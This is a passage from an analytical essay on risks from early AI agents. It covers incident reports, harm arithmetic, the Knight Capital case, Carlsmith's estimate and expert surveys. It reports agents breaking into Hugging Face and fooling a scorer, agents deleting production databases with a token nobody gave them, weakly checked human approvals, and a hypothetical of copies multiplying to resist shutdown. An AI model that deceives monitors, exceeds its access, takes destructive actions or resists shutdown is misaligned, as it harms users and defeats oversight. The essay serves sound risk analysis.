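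A model might also learn from what happens to other models. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the break-in. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* worried that this could teach future AIs not to get caught. Accounts of the incident will very likely be in future models' training data, but nobody has shown that models learn this kind of lesson from reports about earlier ones.

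### Will there be another clear warning?

Cotra called the break-in a major warning shot but wrote that she was "not sure that we will get another warning shot before it's too late". She expects later groups of agents to hide their actions better, since the methods the July agents developed to fool a scorer could also fool a person reading the records. She also thinks that AI companies could hide future problems without solving them.

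She told Axios that concentrating on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months and will look for the remaining holes. She wants minimum standards that apply to every company, and research on how to train models that aren't motivated to cheat on tests.

Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the incident with her, worries that later investigations will be harder. The team already needed an AI to read the transcripts, and he expects future models may be more willing to sabotage such work. Another commenter on the report feared that a monitor reading one agent at a time could miss a plot spread across many agents, because no single transcript would reveal it.

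titotal's reasoning points the other way, since there will be many more models, made by many companies, and some will surely be careless. Anthropic's disclosures in October confirm that small incidents continue. But careless systems are also the easiest to catch and retrain, so incidents may become rarer even if the remaining risk grows. A quiet year could mean that developers have fixed their models or that the models have become better at hiding.

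Companies can reduce this uncertainty by testing their monitors with planted cases, much as Anthropic did when it asked an outside expert to act as an evil Claude. If staff secretly stage 50 break-ins and the monitors catch 48, a year without alarms is fairly good evidence that little misbehavior is going on, but it is very weak evidence if the monitors catch only 10. Even a good result would apply only to the tricks the staff had thought of.

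## Can a confused system do great harm?

The hypothetical stock agent left a region's pharmacies without insulin even though it had no hostile aim. The damage such a system can do depends on how often it makes mistakes, how many actions it takes, how much authority it has, and how quickly someone can undo the results.

### The arithmetic of accidental harm

As a rough formula:

Lasting harm per day = actions per day × chance that an action is harmful × share that nobody can undo × average damage

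An agent's authority mostly affects how much damage each mistake does. An ordinary mistake by an agent that can delete a hospital's records may do much more damage than the worst mistake by one that can only edit drafts.

If AI agents took a hundred million actions a day and one in a million was harmful, they would take 100 harmful actions every day. Both numbers are invented, because lists of incidents can't supply a failure rate. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this about the 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry*.

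The share of those 100 acts that do lasting damage is also uncertain. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. The share is much higher in reports of actual damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing people's files. Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to undo.

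| Assumption | Harmful acts per day | Permanent per day | Permanent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can undo everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8% are permanent, as for agents' actions in general | 100 | 0.8 | 292 |
| 40% are permanent, as in the reports of file damage | 100 | 40 | 14,600 |

The truth is probably between the last two rows. Harmful actions are harder to reverse than typical ones. Deleting a file, for example, is both riskier and harder to undo than reading it. But people seldom complain publicly about a mistake they fixed in a minute, so the 40% is probably too high.

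Even when few mistakes are permanent, they can account for most of the cost. If a reversible mistake costs $100 to fix and a permanent one does $1 million of damage, the mistakes in the middle row cost about $810,000 a day, and nearly 99% of that comes from the permanent ones. Making half of the permanent mistakes reversible would save about $400,000 a day, compared with about $5,000 from halving the number of reversible mistakes.

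### When every copy errs at once

An average of 100 harmful acts a day can arise in two very different ways. If the agents err independently, the daily count stays close to 100, and a day with more than 150 would come less than once in a thousand years. A repair team that can handle 200 cases a day would always keep up.

Now suppose that the agents share one flaw, that an unusual circumstance triggers it on one day in a thousand, and that they do 100,000 harmful things on that day. The average is still 100 a day, but the same team would need 500 days to clear the backlog. Before the day of the failure, the agents would have had a perfect record for almost three years, on average.

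Experiments suggest that agents' mistakes cluster around particular traps. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline scenarios and ran current models on them. Each scenario had a twin with the same task but without the hazard blamed for the incident. One scenario copied a July 2025 case in which a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. In it, the routine tests for a small program used the same database as the live site, so an agent that ran them to check its work wiped the live records. The models did this in about half of their runs, but never in the twin, where the tests had a temporary database.

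In the 48 tests that involved no attacker, five models from four companies repeated the reported harm in 20% to 31% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the twin tests. An agent that seems to fail once in a million actions may therefore be almost perfectly safe in most situations but fail one time in four in a few others. If a popular software template created one of those situations, agents from several companies could fail in the same week.

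Wang and colleagues started from past incidents, so their rates don't measure how common traps are. Newer models may also avoid more of them. On 63 of the tests, including some with attackers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs, while the rates for the five older models ranged from 15% to 35%.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Software with no aims has lost a trading firm hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how this happened on 1 August 2012.

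Knight's order router took customers' orders and split them into smaller ones for the stock exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades to determine when Power Peg should stop, and nobody retested the function. In 2012 engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and gave it the same on-switch. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

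When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $2 million per customer order.

The error was small. It became costly because the router was fast and had direct access to the exchanges, with no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. The account that filled up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account passed it. The SEC said the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". If the loss built up evenly, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

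Knight's staff had chances to stop the faulty trading sooner. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. While the router was sending faulty orders, staff guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then started running Power Peg too.

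Some other investors also got worse prices than they should have, because in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Even so, Knight's loss was about a third of the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues use to separate local damage from a large accident.

### An agent that deleted the wrong platform

AI agents now make errors of this kind with more general tools. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wiped a live platform that held two and a half years of students' coursework. The platform's owner, who writes as alexeyondata, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

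He managed his servers with Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud equipment based on a file listing what exists. He had changed computers and left that file behind, so Terraform ran as if nothing existed and began building duplicates. He stopped Terraform and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the duplicates with the originals. The agent replaced the current list with the old one, which described the live platform, and then used Terraform to destroy everything on it. The agent had said this would be cleaner than deleting items one by one, and he thought that sounded logical.

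The database was deleted, along with the automatic backups he was relying on. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. He blamed himself, with some reason, because the agent had advised him to keep his new project separate from the live platform and he had refused in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

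Two months later, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and did so with a password-like token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored in the same volume. Asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

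The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data after Crane published his account. Railway employee Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that anyone who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions requested by a program took effect at once. Railway has since given programs the same 48 hours. The agent could have made the same mistake under the new rule, but it would have been much easier to undo.

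Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes honest mistakes, in which an agent misjudges how much an action will affect, from overeagerness, in which it understands the goal but takes steps its user wouldn't approve. The first case was an honest mistake. The PocketOS incident involved both, because the agent used a token nobody had given it for the job and was also wrong about what it was deleting. Neither kind of failure requires an aim that conflicts with the user's.

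These cases are not unusual among reported incidents. Of the 72 incidents in which Wang and colleagues found real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker, and the most common harm was lost data.

### Industrial accidents and their limit

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of capable AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The comparison is only partly comforting, since industrial accidents can kill thousands of people. But most stay local because nothing is working to make them bigger or to stop people from fixing the problem. Knight's router didn't hide its trades or reconnect itself after staff stopped it, as a system with the goal of continuing to trade might have done.

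A shutdown effort that would end an accident can fail if the system resists by replacing the copies it loses. Suppose 1,000 faulty copies of an agent are running, and staff shut down 60% of those remaining every hour. If nothing replaces them, about 10 are left after five hours. But if each surviving copy starts two more every hour, the number grows by a fifth each hour (0.4 × 3 = 1.2), and after five hours there are about 2,500. Staff would have to shut down more than two-thirds every hour to make the number fall.

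Some accidents spread without any purpose behind them. A power failure can move from line to line as each loss overloads the next, and at Knight Capital the attempted repair spread the fault. Repairs also fail when they depend on whatever broke, as when backups are lost along with the data. An accident could therefore become very large if many organisations relied on the same model, it made the same mistake in all of them, and their recovery plans relied on it too.

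A confused agent may also behave more like an opponent than a broken machine would. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted on a false belief for days and helped one another do so. Such agents can enlarge an accident and obstruct its repair because they are sure they are doing their job. The comparison to an accident fits a router or a single careless deletion well, but it fits persistent agents less well as they become more capable.

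### More authority and less checking

Better agents should make fewer mistakes, but people will also use them more and trust them further. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that today's AI systems have limited roles and people checking their output mostly because they aren't yet capable enough for heavier use. Once they are, companies will probably run them autonomously on a massive scale, because doing so will be very productive. The essay is about misaligned systems, but its reasoning applies equally to confused ones.

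Suppose the next generation of agents makes a tenth as many mistakes per action, takes 20 times as many actions, and has enough authority that the average mistake does five times the damage. Total harm would rise tenfold (20 × 5 ÷ 10). Greater reliability reduces total harm only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the increase in actions multiplied by the increase in damage per mistake.

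One objection is that nobody will trust an unreliable system with much, and some evidence supports this. In the study of a million tool calls, Anthropic found that 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. The owner of the coursework platform stopped letting agents run Terraform commands after his accident. People who use Claude Code a lot interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they haven't simply stopped watching.

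But the authority people give AI systems has been growing quickly. New users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who have completed 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across releases of new models, which suggests that familiarity with the tool, and not only better models, led people to hand over more work.

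Human oversight is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in which one ordinary request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests, about 5% refused. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a real owner, but the owner of the coursework platform had also watched the fatal command go by.

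Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have by default used an automated check instead of asking the user. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison, but the gap is large. In one case at Anthropic, the check stopped Claude from killing processes across about two thousand groups of running programs. The queued deletions would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

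The automated check let 11% of the dangerous commands through, while people let 86% through. This roughly eightfold improvement would disappear if agents attempted eight times as many dangerous commands because people left them running longer and on bigger jobs. The check can also fail in the same way for all those users, since they depend on similar models. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, the check missed 17%. In those cases it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

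The reply that people won't trust unreliable systems also assumes that they will notice the unreliability in time. They will almost never see a shared flaw that shows up one day in a thousand, and they don't always draw the general lesson from small failures. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its systems mistakenly traded on leftover test data. According to the SEC, the firm fixed that particular problem without asking whether its other systems, which already included Power Peg, could also send bad orders.

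## How likely is each outcome?

Forecasts about early general AI often seem to conflict because some describe a typical system, some the chance that any system will be dangerous, and others how bad the worst failure could be. Knight Capital's order router worked properly on most days before August 2012, but the firm could not have learned from those days how bad its worst one would be. Even one person's forecasts can sound both optimistic and pessimistic. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said that "the risk from present models is low" but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

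### Three answers from one set of beliefs

Suppose that developers build fifty early systems, and that each has a 2% chance of being seriously dangerous. The numbers are invented. A typical system is then 98% likely not to be dangerous, though it may be muddled. If the systems are independent, the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Now suppose that a dangerous system has a 1% chance of causing a large accident before people stop it. Each system's chance of causing one is then 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, and the chance that at least one of the fifty does is about 1%. Someone with these beliefs could consistently say that most early systems will be muddled, that at least one will probably be dangerous, and that a large accident is unlikely.

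The 64% figure assumes that the systems fail independently. If they instead share a single possible flaw, so that either all fifty are dangerous or none is, the chance that at least one is dangerous stays at 2%. But if the flaw is present, people would have no safe system to use against the dangerous ones. The average number of dangerous systems is one whether the failures are independent or shared.

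The next table adds an intermediate case, with a 1% chance that all systems share a flaw and, if they don't, about a 1% chance that each system has a flaw of its own.

| Number of systems | Independent faults | Half the risk shared | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 40% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% | 2% |

Real systems probably fall in between. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and even separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. As with the timing of attacks, copies of one model add much less variety than models from different companies.

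Doubt about the 2% has much the same effect as a shared flaw. Someone might think early systems are equally likely to carry no risk or a 4% risk each. The average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of fifty is dangerous is half of 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 43%. So two people can agree on the risk from a single system and still disagree about how likely it is that at least one in the group is dangerous.

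### Carlsmith's estimate from 2021

One way to estimate the chance of the worst outcome is to split it into steps and multiply their probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) did this for the years up to 2070. Carlsmith wrote it before ChatGPT, so his figures are now mainly of historical interest, but many people still use his terms to argue about the risk.

He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Each probability in the table assumes that the claims above it are true.

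| Claim | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
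| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10%.

He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". Low and high guesses for each step gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also saw that the method could mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier claims have come true, and they hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the total. A catastrophe could also happen without all six claims being true.

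Companies now sell AI agents, and AI models have done original mathematics and broken into a hardened network. Treating the first two claims as already true and changing nothing else gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. But the other numbers should probably change too. Carlsmith put only 40% on the claim about safe versions partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and there is less time if the systems arrive decades early.

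The difficulty of building safe versions matters for both early and later systems. Early systems matter most in the claim about $1 trillion of damage, where their failures lower Carlsmith's total. He gave that claim a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected "a good number of warning shots" first, which people might respond to well enough. His last two claims are about what happens after failures have become enormous.

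None of the six numbers is the chance that an early system will be dangerous, because Carlsmith's damage threshold is far too high and he counted only systems that seek power. He puts the cost of the Chernobyl disaster at about $770 billion, and an AI accident that cost as much would fall below the threshold. His calculation also leaves out an agent that cuts off a region's insulin by misreading a price list, because that agent is not seeking power.

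### What surveys have asked

Most surveys also include a question about the worst outcome. In 2023, AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and one question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

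AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey used four wordings of the question about extinction. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth, which was about people failing to control AI. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be likelier than extinction from AI in general, but different people answered each wording, and a modest difference between the groups is enough to produce this result.

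The choice of respondents makes a larger difference. People at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question before the event. They had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers to the researchers' question. Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. According to the paper, these judgments are not independent, because the models probably repeat their training data, which includes published expert polls. The 241 answers may therefore be little better evidence than a single answer.

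Averages can also hide how divided experts are. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a survey in which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for catastrophe very weak, and still others said that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

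In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers said they worried most about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. This is compatible with the 5% median, since someone can take a 5% chance of extinction seriously and still worry more about harm that is already happening.

### Smaller harms and nearer dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer to the question about early systems. It reports forecasts from a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters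 and 35% among the public.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough chance of 16% to 18% that it happens by then. The causes they named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, so they see mistakes as a leading potential cause of serious harm.

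The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' median for 2030 was 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. For 2100, the medians were 2% and 10%. So, much like the person with the fifty invented systems, the experts think a deadly or very expensive AI event will probably happen by 2050 but a global catastrophe is unlikely even by 2100.

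*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds from September to November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, they put the chance above 10% for 18 of the risks if governments and companies took no new precautions. For AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the average was about 17% without new precautions and 9% with practical, cost-effective ones.

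Even with precautions, no risk fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn against calculating one as if the risks were independent, because catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. If the 24 risks were independent and each stood at exactly 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%.

Their numbers are probably too high for other reasons. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, although a catastrophe there meant at least about 800 million deaths.

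The study had one category for AI pursuing its own goals and another for AI that lacks ability or reliability. These roughly match misaligned and confused systems, but the experts did not apply them consistently. One put a coding agent that deleted a live database in the first category because deleting the data was part of its plan for finishing its task. Others denied that AI has goals at all. Experts who gave the same percentage may therefore have been estimating different things.

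Almost no survey covers early general AI specifically. The closest is a poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, summarised in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Asked whether AI that can improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all. The question didn't mention the first general systems, and respondents rated plausibility rather than estimating probabilities.

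Some assessments concern systems that are arriving now. METR judged that agents in early 2026 could plausibly start small rogue deployments, and Cotra expects more capable agents to be able to start lasting ones within months. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned on 12 September 2026 that a swarm of agents could be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not put more work into safeguards. None of these assessments gives a numerical probability.

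### What official assessments say

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats unreliable systems and loss of control separately. It says that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, and that agents make failures riskier because people have less opportunity to step in. It also says that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. When it was published in February, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face, it judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* summarises its conclusions.

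Whether the break-in was a loss of control depends on the definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the official report's definition, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". The July agents don't meet it, since Hugging Face locked out the last of them within days. Uuk and colleagues say that control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, and the incident arguably meets that definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively hand over control, without any hostile act by a machine. Depending on the definition, one person could truthfully answer "it has happened", "very unlikely" and "quite likely" to questions about "loss of control".

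### Why every estimate is weak

There are few cases to learn from. Suppose people had watched ten early systems and none had caused a large accident. The chance of such a clean record would be 98% if the true risk per system were 0.2%, 82% if it were 2%, and 35% if it were 10%. The record would thus be only weak evidence against a 10% risk. But over the next fifty independent systems, a 0.2% risk would mean about a 10% chance of at least one large accident, while a 10% risk would make one almost certain.

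Laboratory experiments provide only some of the missing evidence. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control, on whether each test measured what it was meant to and whether the result would carry over to real use. They called the overall case "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. Two of the studies tested whether AI can copy itself without help, and their results conflicted. No study scored high on carrying over to real use. Researchers may never be able to responsibly run realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities.

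Forecasters outside the companies also work from an incomplete list of failures, because developers don't publish every problem and often keep stronger models in-house.

AI systems change faster than the estimates do. Uuk and colleagues published in October 2026 but covered models only up to mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute closed its survey on 10 June, four weeks before OpenAI's agents began the test that led to the break-in. An estimate based on past models may be too high if developers have fixed the old faults, or too low if newer models can do more damage.

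People also disagree about which systems count as general AI. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of researchers said that general AI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. Only the first group can count the break-in as damage done by an early general AI system. For the others, it is evidence about predecessors.
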